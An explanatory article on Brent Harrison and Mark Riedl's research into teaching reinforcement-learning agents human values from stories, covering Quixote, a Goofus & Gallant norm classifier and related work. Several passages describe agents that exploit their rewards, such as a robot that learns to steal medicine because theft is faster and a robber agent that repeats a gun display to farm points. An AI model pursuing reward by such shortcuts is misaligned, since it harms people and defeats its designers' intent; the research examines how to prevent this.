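# Brent Harrison on teaching human values to AI agents through stories

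## Brent Harrison's career and the argument for learning values from stories

Brent Harrison is a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky who works on machine learning, storytelling and the training of artificial agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to pursue a goal. In 2016, Harrison and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed that these agents could learn human values from stories. The proposal is part of research on value alignment. Harrison's papers define a value-aligned agent as one that pursues only goals that benefit people.

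### Career

Harrison earned a bachelor's degree at Auburn University in 2008, then a master's (2012) and a doctorate (2014) in computer science at North Carolina State University, according to a biographical sketch from the University of Kentucky (2020). He was a research scientist at Georgia Tech from 2014 to 2017. Riedl directed the Entertainment Intelligence Lab there, and he and Harrison wrote their first papers on stories and values together. Harrison moved to Kentucky as an assistant professor in 2017, and the university's *Directory* now lists him as an associate professor.

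The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Office of Naval Research funded the early work. In the Office of Naval Research's *Story Time* (2016), the program manager Marc Steinberg explained the interest by saying that people use narrative to make sense of the world, so it might one day be an effective way to explain policies or ethics to a robot. By 2020 Harrison was also a co-investigator on a National Science Foundation grant for "practical value alignment" through stories. He has also published on other subjects, including online advertising and a family of enzymes, according to his biographical sketch.

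Harrison's University of Kentucky faculty page describes the general aim of building systems that "can better understand and interact with humans", which includes helping them understand how people communicate, what they value and what their personalities are like. The interests listed there include game design and computational storytelling. Harrison was still pursuing the 2016 idea in January 2025, as a co-author with Riedl of *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025), which presented a dataset drawn from a children's comic strip.

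### Why an agent might steal medicine

Riedl and Harrison explain the problem through the example of a robot that has to fetch a prescription drug and bring it home. A person would see a doctor, withdraw some money, wait in line at the pharmacy and pay. Whether the robot does the same depends on how its designers train it. Harrison and Riedl use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

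Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, define the task as a Markov decision process, the standard form in the field. It consists of a set of states S (for example, the robot is at the bank without a prescription), a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, since the same action can have different outcomes; a doctor, for example, may decline to prescribe. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action. The discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. The agent has to find a policy π, a rule that picks an action in every state.

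It finds one by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Each time it acts, it receives some reward r, lands in a new state s′, and corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available to the agent in the new state. After enough trials, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

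Suppose the reward function gives 10 points for arriving home with the drug and nothing for anything else, and γ is 0.9. If the robot can get home in 4 steps by stealing the drug or 10 by buying it, theft is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, about 6.6 points, and purchase 10 × 0.9¹⁰, about 3.5, so the robot learns to steal. (With γ at 1 the two routes tie, but any small penalty per step, for time or battery charge, makes theft the better option again.) Paying for the drug adds steps without adding reward. Harrison and Riedl likewise explain that an agent rewarded only for getting the drug will lean toward theft because theft takes the fewest actions.

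A designer can fix this by rewriting the reward function so that seeing the doctor and paying the pharmacist also earn points. For Harrison and Riedl, learning from stories means deriving such a reward function from stories about the task. Policy shaping leaves the reward function unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions using a separate rating of conduct. If training alone gives the robot a 0.7 chance of stealing and a 0.3 chance of queuing, and the two acts are rated 0.1 and 0.9, then multiplying each chance by its rating and rescaling the results to sum to one gives about a 0.21 chance of stealing and a 0.79 chance of queuing. The robot now mostly queues, although theft would still earn as much reward as before. Harrison's 2016 systems work on the reward function. Policy shaping came later, in agents that use a classifier of social norms, which Al Nahian, Frazier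 and colleagues describe in *Learning Norms from Stories*.

### The 2016 argument

Riedl and Harrison made the case for stories in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), a paper for a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Phoenix that February. They write in the abstract that successful value alignment should ensure that an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad rather than task-specific ability, cannot harm people either on purpose or by accident.

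The argument starts from the claim that programmers cannot list human values exhaustively. The pharmacy example makes this plausible. A rule against stealing blocks one shortcut but leaves the robot free to cut in line or forge the prescription, and each further rule leaves further gaps. In the position paper *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) makes the more general claim that writing out a comprehensive set of values or rewards by hand is intractable in a domain as complex as the real world. Nobody offers a proof, but Riedl and Harrison do argue for this step, and it is the strongest in their argument.

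They conclude that agents should learn values instead. This follows only if a list must be complete to be useful. A designer might forbid a few grave acts by hand and let the agent learn manners, and the impossibility of writing a full list doesn't rule out that combination.

The established way to teach values to agents was by demonstration. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a program observes behavior and infers the reward function that best explains it. In *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, a February 2016 report by the Atlanta station WABE, Harrison said that teaching values this way would take "a great deal of demonstrations or critique", which would be difficult for the teachers. He said that stories are plentiful and full of information about what people find important, which makes them "ideal for training agents to behave in socially acceptable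 ways". Riedl supplied the other quotations in that report and most of those in the 2016 press coverage.

In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) add a practical reason for teaching through stories. A demonstration is typically a complete run through the environment in which the agent will act, so the demonstrator must already know how that environment works. A storyteller doesn't need this knowledge, and can describe collecting a prescription without having seen the robot's map of the town. The argument has merit as a point about what the teacher must know, but it does not establish how much work either method takes.

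Demonstrations rarely show what to avoid. A person who demonstrates a lawful purchase never shows the theft, whereas fables and children's books are full of bad conduct and its consequences. Stories have this advantage in principle, but Harrison and Riedl's first experiment did not use it. For their simulated pharmacy, they built a plot graph by hand, a map of the events a story about the errand may contain and the order they may come in. Every event in it was acceptable. The agent avoided theft because theft did not advance any story and so earned no points. The forum post *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* reproduces a comment in which Riedl acknowledged that Quixote, the system the two researchers built on the idea, had not learned a rule against stealing. He said it "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating the stories it received.

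The argument depends most on its last step, which the abstract calls a hypothesis: an artificial intelligence that can read and understand stories can learn the values that the culture behind them tacitly holds. This assumes that machines can understand stories and that the text contains those values in a form a machine can recover.

### What stories contain and what they leave out

Riedl's single-author position paper is the fullest defense of that hypothesis. It is about narrative intelligence, the ability to craft, tell, understand and respond emotionally to stories. One use it proposes is "machine enculturation," which means instilling norms, customs and etiquette in computers so that they relate to people more easily and avoid harming them. Riedl argues that protagonists enact the values of their culture, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. People need no training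 to tell stories or to draw lessons from them. A written story can also state what a character is thinking, which someone watching a demonstration cannot see.

The same paper lists the obstacles, the first of which challenges the hypothesis itself. People write for other people and leave out what readers already know. A news report of a bank robbery contains the details that set it apart from other bank robberies. A program that read a thousand such reports might never learn what all robberies have in common, because in a sense every story worth telling is an outlier. Writers also tend to leave out tacit rules, so few novels mention that a customer paid.

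Riedl suggests ways around this. When a story dwells on an unexpected obstacle, a reader can infer what normally happens. Researchers can also pay members of the public to write typical, uneventful accounts of a situation, in as much detail as the machine needs. Some children's books already do this for events such as a visit to the doctor or the first day of school. Other difficulties remain. A program needs common sense to follow a plot, and it has to interpret metaphors and work out the order of events when a story uses flashbacks. Characters also do things that a given robot cannot.

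Commissioning stories solves the problem of omission but weakens the original argument. Novels, films and news stories are abundant, but Riedl told WABE that artificial intelligence was not yet able to understand such complicated artifacts. The researchers therefore asked people for very simple stories, closer to explanations. Somebody has to request and pay for these, just as somebody has to arrange demonstrations. This leaves the more modest claim that an untrained person can supply a story more easily than a demonstration.

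Machine comprehension has improved a great deal since then. For the 2025 dataset, Al Nahian and colleagues told OpenAI's model GPT-4o whether the behavior in each comic panel upheld or violated social principles, and had it name the two most at stake. Human reviewers checked 100 random panels and accepted at least one of the two principles 93% of the time, and both 61% of the time. People had more trouble agreeing with one another. In an earlier attempt, crowd workers labeled 400 panels from a fixed list of 27 principles, and often chose different principles for the same panel. Their agreement was 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since doing homework before watching television can count as both responsible and obedient. The verdict on the behavior was also already given, so the workers disagreed only about which principle applied. Still, the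 publisher designed these comics to teach one clear lesson. If readers disagree about the principle even there, a machine that extracts a novel's values is probably choosing among several defensible readings.

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), a paper from outside the group, objects that stories may be too sparse to describe sophisticated behavior such as driving a car. In Harrison and Riedl's papers, the agent fills the gaps between story events by trial and error, which partly answers the objection. That seems fine for walking to a pharmacy. But in driving, much of what matters morally happens within those gaps, in distances and fractions of a second, where only the reward function guides the agent's trial and error.

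### Whose stories

Even a machine that read perfectly would absorb the values of whatever it read. In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil, We Should Teach It*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno called the choice of stories "a political question" and saw no way to avoid filtering them. Riedl disliked the idea of a curator who claims to know better than society what is right. He wanted to include everything, even scripture, science fiction and antiheroes, reasoning that more examples make the average behavior easier to find. According to a National Academies account, Riedl said that different cultures will need different agents and asked who will decide what an agent reads.

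The 2025 paper, which Riedl co-authored, instead recommends a small, well-curated collection. It warns that text from the web carries the biases of online communities and that crowd workers are not experts. The change is understandable, since a few hundred clear lessons may teach a machine more than a much larger number of ambiguous ones. But it leaves the choice of values to a curator, in this case the publisher of a children's magazine.

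Under either policy, what a culture approves of can still differ from what is good for people. Stories teach cultural approval, while Harrison's papers define value alignment by what is good for people. Riedl's position paper moves from approval to benefit when it predicts that agents acting on social values will naturally avoid harming people wherever possible. The prediction holds for paying the pharmacist but fails wherever a society's stories celebrate cruelty, and the paper simply assumes that such cases will not dominate.

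Riedl had limited expectations. He told Vice "I don't believe in Skynet scenarios", referring to the hostile machine of the *Terminator* films, and hoped for systems with values about as good as ours. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a Georgia Tech press release, he described the technique as best suited to robots with a narrow purpose and as "a primitive first step" toward general moral reasoning. Vice also quotes a caveat from the workshop paper that an agent with a reward signal from stories will act in as human a way as it can, but extreme circumstances may still produce "psychotic-appearing behavior". In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl count the agent's freedom to depart from the story in extreme situations as an advantage. Both papers describe the same freedom, which a robot that finds the pharmacy's register closed could use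 to come back the next day or to steal the drugs.

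## How Quixote turns stories into rewards

Riedl and Harrison built Quixote to put this argument into practice. It turns a collection of stories about one task into a reward function, which then trains an agent by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described above. They tried the approach in two simulations in 2016. For Pharmacy World, the simulated errand, they did the language work by hand. For Robbery World, a simulated bank robbery, Quixote started from stories that members of the public had written.

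### From stories to a plot graph

The robbery stories were a set of 60 that Harrison and Riedl reused from *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013). Boyang Li and colleagues had collected them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers described how they thought a bank robbery would happen. They had to write simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns, and to call the robber John and the teller Sally. In one story, John shows Sally his gun and demands the money. Sally hands it over and calls the police after he leaves, and a court convicts him.

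People tell the same story in different words, skip steps and make mistakes, so Quixote first has to clean the collection. It takes its method from Scheherazade, a program that Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl introduced in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* to build interactive fiction from crowdsourced stories. The method groups sentences with similar meanings into clusters, and each cluster becomes an event. "John showed Sally his gun" and "John pointed a gun at Sally" would probably fall into the same cluster. The method discards sentences that fit no cluster.

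The program then compares pairs of events to find the order in which the stories place them. The result is a plot graph, which Harrison and Riedl define as a tuple G = ⟨E, P, M⟩. E is the set of events. P is a set of precedence relations, where x → y means that x must happen before y, but not necessarily immediately before. M is a set of mutual exclusions, pairs of events that never occur in the same story, such as buying the strong drug and buying the weak one. When two mutually exclusive events both precede a third, either one is enough to allow the third. The graph can also mark some events as optional.

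A plot graph covers many more stories than the ones it was built from. The 60 robbery stories yielded about 350,000 plots, most of which differ only slightly in the order of events.

### Matching events to actions

The storytellers knew nothing about the simulation, so some of their events correspond to no action that an agent can take. Quixote looks for matches by comparing the sentences in each event with a short English label for each action. It uses word2vec, a technique that represents every word as a vector (a list of numbers) and gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. Quixote adds up the word vectors in each sentence and each label, then calculates the similarity between an event E and an action A:

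sim(E, A) = (1 / n_E) Σ cos(e, A)

The sum runs over the sentence vectors e in the event, and n_E is the number of sentences. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If an event has three sentences whose cosines with a label are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the similarity is 0.7. The designer sets a threshold, and any action whose similarity is above it counts as a match. An event with no matching action is removed from every plot.

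Adding word vectors discards word order. "Sally gives John the money" and "John gives Sally the money" contain the same words, so their vectors have the same sum, even though only one sentence describes a robbery.

### Why the agent keeps its place in the story

Quixote arranges the plots in a trajectory tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is one acceptable plot, and plots that begin the same way share a path until they diverge. The agent's state now has two parts, the state of the world (s) and the node it has reached in the tree (n). The reward function can be written as

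R((s, n), a) = b × w if action a completes an event that comes next after n, and −1 otherwise.

The designer chooses the base reward b. In Pharmacy World, the weight w is the share of stories that contain the event, and in Robbery World it is the similarity between the event and the action. Whenever the agent earns a reward, it also moves down the tree.

Without the tree, an agent could collect the same reward endlessly. If entering the bank always added 2 points and leaving always subtracted 1, a robber could gain a point on every round trip and would never get to the robbery. With the tree, the agent earns points for entering the bank only when that is the next event in a plot, and it then has to do something else to earn more.

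The tree also lets the agent keep track of what has already happened. Q-learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision, but events in stories often depend on something that happened much earlier. Each node stands for one history, so including the node in the state makes the assumption hold. This also makes the learning problem larger, in proportion to the number of nodes. Harrison and Riedl accept this because training happens in advance and, in principle, only once per environment.

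The penalty of 1 point for every other action pushes the agent toward a short route between events.

### Pharmacy World

Pharmacy World is a grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home a drug, preferably the strong one, which requires money and a prescription. To get a prescription, it must have a medical examination, which fails a quarter of the time. It can withdraw or steal money, and buy or steal drugs. The weak drug needs no prescription, so an agent that fails both examinations can still finish the errand lawfully.

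Vice reported that the pharmacy stories were written for the experiment. In the version that *Towards Learning From Stories* describes, the hand-built plot graph generated 213 stories, which made a tree of 827 nodes. Harrison and Riedl also linked the nodes to the simulation by hand. The experiment therefore tested the tree, the rewards and the learning, but not Quixote's ability to extract anything from text.

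They set the base reward at 10 and the discount factor at 1, so rewards add up. In an invented example, a lawful trip completes four events that occur in every story, worth 10 points each, and one that occurs in half of them, worth 5. It also takes 20 other moves at −1 each, for a total of 45 − 20 = 25 points. A theft completes two of the events that occur in every story and takes 8 other moves, for a total of 20 − 8 = 12. So the agent learns to buy the drug, although stealing it is quicker.

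The outcome depends on the base reward. With a base of 2 in the same example, the lawful trip brings 9 − 20 = −11 points and the theft 4 − 8 = −4, so the agent learns to steal. Theft scores higher at any base below 4.8. Harrison and Riedl write that they know of no definitive technique for setting these values, and they used a base of 10 because it produced acceptable policies in practice. The stories therefore did not fully determine the agent's conduct, because someone who already knew what acceptable conduct looked like also had to pick a number that produced it.

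Weighting events by how often they occur could also give important events too little reward. Harrison and Riedl reason that storytellers include important events more often, but storytellers also tend to omit the obvious. If few of them mention paying, the agent earns little reward for it. The hand-drawn graph avoided this problem, but a graph built from real stories might not.

After 200,000 training episodes, the agent behaved lawfully in all three situations it could face. It went to the clinic first. If the examination there succeeded, it withdrew money at the bank, bought the strong drug and went home. If the examination failed, it still went to the bank, then tried the doctor's office before going to the pharmacy. If both examinations failed, which should happen about one time in sixteen, it bought the weak drug. Harrison and Riedl say a simpler reward would encourage theft. The arithmetic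 makes that a safe prediction, but they report no run with such a reward to test it.

### Robbery World

The bank robbery was a harder test because it began with real text. Robbery World has three characters (John, Sally and the police), two locations (inside and outside the bank) and 97 possible actions, such as showing a gun, opening the cash register and pressing the alarm. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, dies or is taken into custody. The agent uses one policy to choose every character's actions.

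Harrison and Riedl first trained the agent without stories. When they rewarded it for reaching any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he took anything. When they rewarded it for John's escape with the money, he walked in, opened the register, took the cash and left without dealing with anyone. Both results are efficient, but neither resembles the robberies in the stories, where John always interacts with Sally or the police.

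For the story-based runs, the base reward was 2, weighted by similarity, and every other action again carried a 1-point penalty. Training took 500,000 episodes. In one run the researchers matched events to actions by hand, and in three others Quixote did the matching with different thresholds. A stricter threshold removes more events, which leaves fewer distinct plots.

| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | Resulting robbery |
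|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | The police never appear |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Close to the run with hand-made matches |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John keeps showing Sally the gun |

The run at 0.7 is the best evidence for the method. Quixote had found no match for Sally taking money from the register or for the police arriving, but the agent learned to include both through trial and error, as Harrison and Riedl intended.

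At 0.6, the matching became too loose. "John sees Sally" is an event in the stories, but no action in the simulation reasonably corresponds to it. Quixote matched it to an action anyway, and for many events it ended up rewarding John for showing the gun. The tree could not prevent this repetition because each display counted as a different event and moved the plot forward.

Harrison and Riedl call a policy "consistent" when its best sequence of actions corresponds to a plot used in training. By this definition, all four story-based policies were consistent, including the one with the repeated gun display. The test is weaker than it sounds because Quixote had already deleted unmatched events from the plots. At 0.8 it found no match for anything the police do, so it deleted those events, and a robbery without police counted as consistent. Harrison and Riedl acknowledge that most people would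 probably find the behavior at 0.6 unnatural. They did not ask outside judges to rate that behavior or the better runs.

### Scripts and values

Harrison and Riedl present Robbery World as a way to make game characters believable, and by that standard a robber who threatens the teller is a success. But the experiment undercuts the claim that Quixote learns values, because the agent learned how people expect a robbery to go. The reward depends only on whether an action comes next in a story, so the same method led one agent to pay for medicine and another to stage an armed robbery. Georgia Tech's press release, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, says that Quixote earns rewards for acting like the protagonist instead of the antagonist, but the reward function doesn't distinguish the two, and the main character in the robbery stories is the robber.

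The lessons Quixote extracts are better described as scripts than as values. A script is the sequence of events that people expect in a familiar situation, and a value would apply more widely. Someone who values honesty pays at the grocery store as well as the pharmacy, but an agent trained on the pharmacy tree has no tree for the grocery store and so no reason to pay there. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* noted that Quixote works best on jobs very similar to its stories. Riedl's comment that the system had not learned "do not steal" fits the reward function, which deducts 1 point for stealing the drug, the same as for a step to the left. On the radio program Science Friday, he described the stories as "really kind of procedures".

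An alternative is to give the agent explicit norms. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued for this approach over inverse reinforcement learning. They mention Riedl and Harrison only in passing, but much of their argument applies to Quixote. People judge an agent's conduct partly by its intentions and reasons, and by what it would have done in other circumstances. An agent that has learned to stand in line should be able to explain that it wants a ticket, or that this is how lines work, but Quixote's agent has only a table of expected rewards to consult.

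Arnold and colleagues also imagine a shopper who can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth 60 points to the shopper, paying for it loses 30, and getting caught loses 100. Ignoring the small penalty for time spent in the shop, buying brings 30 points and stealing brings 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of getting caught. Stealing is therefore the better choice whenever p is below 0.3, and a program that infers its values from watching this shopper will learn to shoplift. The robbery shows that Quixote has the same weakness when it learns from its storytellers.

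Arnold and colleagues propose stating norms in logic and letting the agent maximize reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. In their example, an agent on a small grid can reach two goals, and a norm forbids the nearer one. The agent goes to the farther goal even if the forbidden one gives a higher reward. A similar ban on theft in Pharmacy World would hold regardless of the base reward the designer chose. Someone still has to supply the norms, and Arnold and colleagues agree with Riedl and Harrison that people cannot write all of morality by hand. They suggest that agents could learn norms from spoken instructions or examples, but concede that learning from examples remains difficult.

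Quixote does better against another of their objections. Under some norms, the right action in a given situation depends on what happened before, and an ordinary reward function cannot capture such a norm unless the state records the relevant history. Quixote's state records it as the agent's place in the tree. Arnold and colleagues warn that an agent that stored its whole history would never encounter the same state twice and so could not generalize. Quixote reduces this problem by recording only the events in its plots, but it can then follow only the history-dependent norms that those plots contain.

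Riedl had already described the technique as best suited to robots with a narrow purpose, and The Next Web (2016) reported the researchers' warning that even value alignment might not prevent all harm to people. For a robot with one job, the lack of general values may not matter much. The usual script for visiting a pharmacy includes waiting and paying, so a robot that follows it treats people properly even if it has no concept of property. This is a reasonable defense of Quixote for routine errands, but it offers little support for the larger hope of teaching a culture's values to a general intelligence.

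### Story Shaping

Riedl's group at Georgia Tech later returned to the idea without Harrison. In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play text games, in which a player reads descriptions and types commands. They used one story per agent and noted that the earlier method had required dozens.

Their program converts the story into a knowledge graph, a set of three-part facts such as (You, DRINK, coffee). It builds a second graph of the game world as the agent plays, and gives the agent a bonus when a new fact in the game matches one from the story. The total reward at each step is

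r′ = r + α(n × ρ) + βrᵉ

where r is the game's own score, n is the number of new matches, ρ is a fixed bonus, rᵉ rewards the agent for discovering more of the world, and α and β set the balance. Because only new facts count, a second cup of coffee earns no further bonus, and the agent doesn't need a trajectory tree to stop it from repeating itself. The story's graph does not record the order of events. This makes the method flexible, but it loses a distinction that can matter morally, since asking and then taking involves the same two acts as taking and then asking.

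Peng and colleagues used human judges. In *9:05*, a game about getting to work in the morning, agents with and without a story won every time, but those with a story averaged 16.3 steps instead of 7.25 because they also did ordinary things such as showering. About 64% of judges thought the agent with a story showed more common sense and awareness of social norms, while 9% chose the other agent. The split was 67% to 8% in a game about buying clothes and 54% to 23% in a game about seeing a doctor, where the difference was not statistically significant. The samples were small, with as few as ten people judging each pair of transcripts. Stories written by ChatGPT also worked, even when they mentioned things that were not in the game, such as a directory in the shopping mall.

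In another experiment, the researchers wrote stories for four characters: an adventurer, a bum, a thief and a thug. Participants read transcripts from two agents and picked the one they thought was trained to play a given character. They chose correctly 63% of the time for the adventurer, 65% for the bum, 58% for the thief and 73% for the thug. Story Shaping could thus teach an agent to act like a thug at least as recognizably as like an adventurer. All the agents won their games. Harrison's own later work used a children's comic strip as its material.

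## Learning social norms from a children's comic and applying them to agents

Quixote could reproduce the usual course of an errand or a robbery, but its stories did not mark which acts people approve of. For their next project, Harrison and Riedl worked with Md Sultan Al Nahian at Kentucky and Spencer Frazier at Georgia Tech, and used stories that do mark this, from *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. The strip puts two characters in the same everyday situation, where Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always misbehaves. The character's name therefore labels every action as good or bad, and the researchers did not have to pay anyone to write or judge the stories.

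Harrison and his colleagues wanted to build a normative prior, a model that learns in advance to judge descriptions of behavior and then biases an agent on other tasks.

### The classifier

In their 2020 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues call behavior normative if it follows the norms a society expects, and non-normative if it departs from them. They took the text of strips from 1995 to 2017, leaving out older ones because social conventions have changed. They also replaced the characters' names with pronouns so that a program could not use the names as a clue. The resulting dataset had 1,387 sentences, half for training and half for testing.

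The best of the four neural networks they tried was BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of English text. It classified 61.4% of the test sentences correctly before any training on the comic and 90.8% afterward. A network designed to detect positive and negative sentiment reached 75.4%. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time.

This doesn't mean that BERT understands manners better than people do, because it was trained on the answers for half of the comic and the people hadn't seen them. The survey also asked people to consider whether the behavior would be surprising in its context, which is slightly different from whether it is proper. Of the sentences they labeled normative, 92.5% were Gallant's, but they missed almost a quarter of his actions. Gallant is a model child, and some of them may have found such good behavior surprising.

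### Transfer to other stories

To see whether their prior worked outside the comic, Al Nahian and colleagues tested it on sentences from *Plotto*, a 1928 catalog of plot situations for writers, and from fan-site summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. Five crowd workers labeled each sentence, and the researchers discarded those on which the workers disagreed too much, leaving 555 of 900 sentences from *Plotto* and 445 of 800 from the summaries. The results therefore cover only the easier cases, where people largely agree.

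The researchers first tried using the classifier on new material without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. BERT did best on *Plotto*, with 74.1%, and XLNet, a similar model, did best on science fiction, with 73.1%.

BERT's accuracy on *Plotto* is much weaker than it looks, because labeling every sentence negative would do about as well. Together, its accuracy, precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) and recall (the share of positive sentences it found) imply that about 256 of every 1,000 sentences are positive and 744 are negative. BERT would label 137 of the positive sentences and 604 of the negative ones correctly, for a total of 741. A program that labeled everything negative would get 744 right.

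The Matthews correlation coefficient gives a fairer measure because it takes the size of both classes into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative labels, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect ones. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. BERT scored 0.338 on *Plotto*, so it had learned something that applies beyond the comic, but not much.

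| Test material | Always guessing the larger class | Best zero-shot accuracy | MCC | BERT after further training | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74% | 74.1% | 0.338 | 83.8% | 0.544 |
| Science fiction | 63% | 73.1% | 0.427 | 87.4% | 0.747 |

The choice of network also mattered. XLNet scored only 54.3% on *Plotto*, and BERT 65.0% on science fiction. Without labels for the new material, a user could not tell which network to choose. Further training on labeled examples from each collection improved the results considerably, but it requires people to label those examples.

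The group's next paper overstates these results by reporting that the classifier reached 83% and 85% accuracy in zero-shot transfer. The tables published in 2020 show scores that high only after further training.

### Three text worlds

The next paper applied the classifier to reinforcement learning. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, built three small text games in which the agent picks from a list of permitted commands. A journal version followed in 2024.

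In Playground World, the agent is on a sports team and has to put on gear, attend a meeting and go out to play. It can also help its teammates or interrupt them, but neither is necessary. In Superhero World, it has to get information from an informant and stop a bank robbery. It can beat the informant and shoot the robbers, or it can do the informant a favor and persuade the robbers to surrender, which takes longer. In Clerk World, it works in a post office and earns points for finding and stamping forms. Each time it helps a customer or coworker, it loses the chance to earn points for one form.

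The classifier takes sentences as input, so the researchers asked 50 crowd workers to describe the actions in their own words. The researchers kept three descriptions of each action, and the game picked one at random whenever the agent acted. The classifier gives each description two scores, L_norm and L_non, for how strongly it matches normative and non-normative behavior. Either score can be positive or negative.

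All the agents use an actor-critic method, in which one neural network (the actor) gives each available action a score, L_a, and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. A standard formula turns the actor's scores into probabilities. The baseline agent learns only from the task reward, R_task. The other three use the classifier as follows:

GG-pos: R = R_task × L_norm

GG-mix: R = R_task × (L_norm − L_non)

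GG-shaped: L′_a = L_a × (L_norm − L_non)

The first two change the reward. GG-shaped uses policy shaping, so its reward stays the same and the classifier changes the actor's scores.

As printed, the first two rules cannot reward kindness that earns no task reward. If stamping a form earns 1 point and the classifier's output is 2, the clerk receives 2 points. Helping a customer earns no task reward, so the clerk receives nothing, because zero multiplied by any output is zero. Adding the two rewards would avoid this, but Al Nahian and colleagues say that sums are hard to tune because one reward can overwhelm the other.

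The shaping rule has a different flaw, which is that adding an arbitrary constant to the actor's scores can change whether the rule makes the agent more or less helpful. Suppose the actor scores helping at −2 and stamping at −1, which gives helping a probability of 27%. The classifier favors helping, with net outputs of 1.5 for helping and 0.5 for stamping. Multiplying the scores by these outputs gives −3 and −0.5, which lowers the probability of helping to 8%. Adding 3 to both original scores makes them 1 and 2. The original probabilities stay the same, because only the difference between scores matters, but multiplication now raises the probability of helping to 62%. Multiplying probabilities instead of scores would avoid the problem, since probabilities are never negative.

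### What the agents learned

Superhero World produced the clearest success. The baseline agent favored the shorter, violent route, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one. The formulas can do this because both routes lead to rewarded actions and the classifier changes the size of the reward. GG-shaped took the peaceful route more than half the time. All the agents earned the maximum task reward.

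This success depended on wording, however. When the researchers trained GG-mix separately on each of the three sets of descriptions, it strongly preferred the peaceful actions with two sets but mixed peaceful and violent ones with the third. The classifier had mislabeled some of that set's descriptions. All three sets described the same acts, so an agent like this could behave badly because someone phrased a good act awkwardly.

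In Playground World, every agent again earned the maximum task reward. The baseline agent learned to skip the optional actions, while about 40% of the actions GG-pos and GG-shaped took were ones the researchers count as normative. But they count every available action that is not on the shortest route to finishing the task, except those that make the agent fail, so annoying a teammate is as normative as helping one. The paper does not break down the 40% by action, so the figure shows that the agents did more than the task required, but not that they behaved well.

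Nor can the classifier be relied on to have steered them toward the better options. The paper lists its average scores for 36 actions:

| Action | Normative score | Non-normative score |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Avoid the meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 |
| Join the meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Prompt the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
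| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

Avoiding the meeting scored higher than joining it, and shooting the robbers scored slightly higher than talking them into surrender. Only beating the informant and walking north, south, east or west had higher non-normative scores than normative ones. The scores for annoying teammates and avoiding the meeting are especially discouraging because Playground World was supposed to be the setting closest to the comic.

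In Clerk World, GG-pos and GG-mix gave almost no help to anyone, as expected from their formulas. GG-shaped took two to six times as many normative actions as the others but earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed. Al Nahian and colleagues present this lower score as a consequence of altruism, because the agent loses a form each time it helps someone.

That is probably only part of the explanation. They note that an increase in normative actions does not account for the fall in task reward late in training. The scores for walking suggest another cause. A clerk has to walk around to find forms, and whenever the actor's scores are positive, the shaping rule makes actions with a negative net output less likely. The agent may therefore have lost some of the points by avoiding walking rather than by helping customers.

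According to the abstract, people perceive the resulting policies as more normative, but the researchers did not ask anyone to judge the agents' behavior. Peng, Cui and colleagues asked people to do this two years later for Story Shaping.

### Reducing non-normative text in GPT-2

Riedl's group also used the classifier on a language model, in a study that did not include Harrison. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) trained copies of a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to write in the style of different story collections. Each copy then continued sentences from its collection, and the classifier checked the results. If it labeled a continuation non-normative, the program added a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

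Crowd workers labeled text generated before and after this training. The share of non-normative sentences fell from 73% to 53% for *Plotto*, from 27% to 18% for science fiction, and from 58% to 23% for *ROCStories*, a collection of short stories about everyday life. These are relative reductions of 27%, 31% and 61%.

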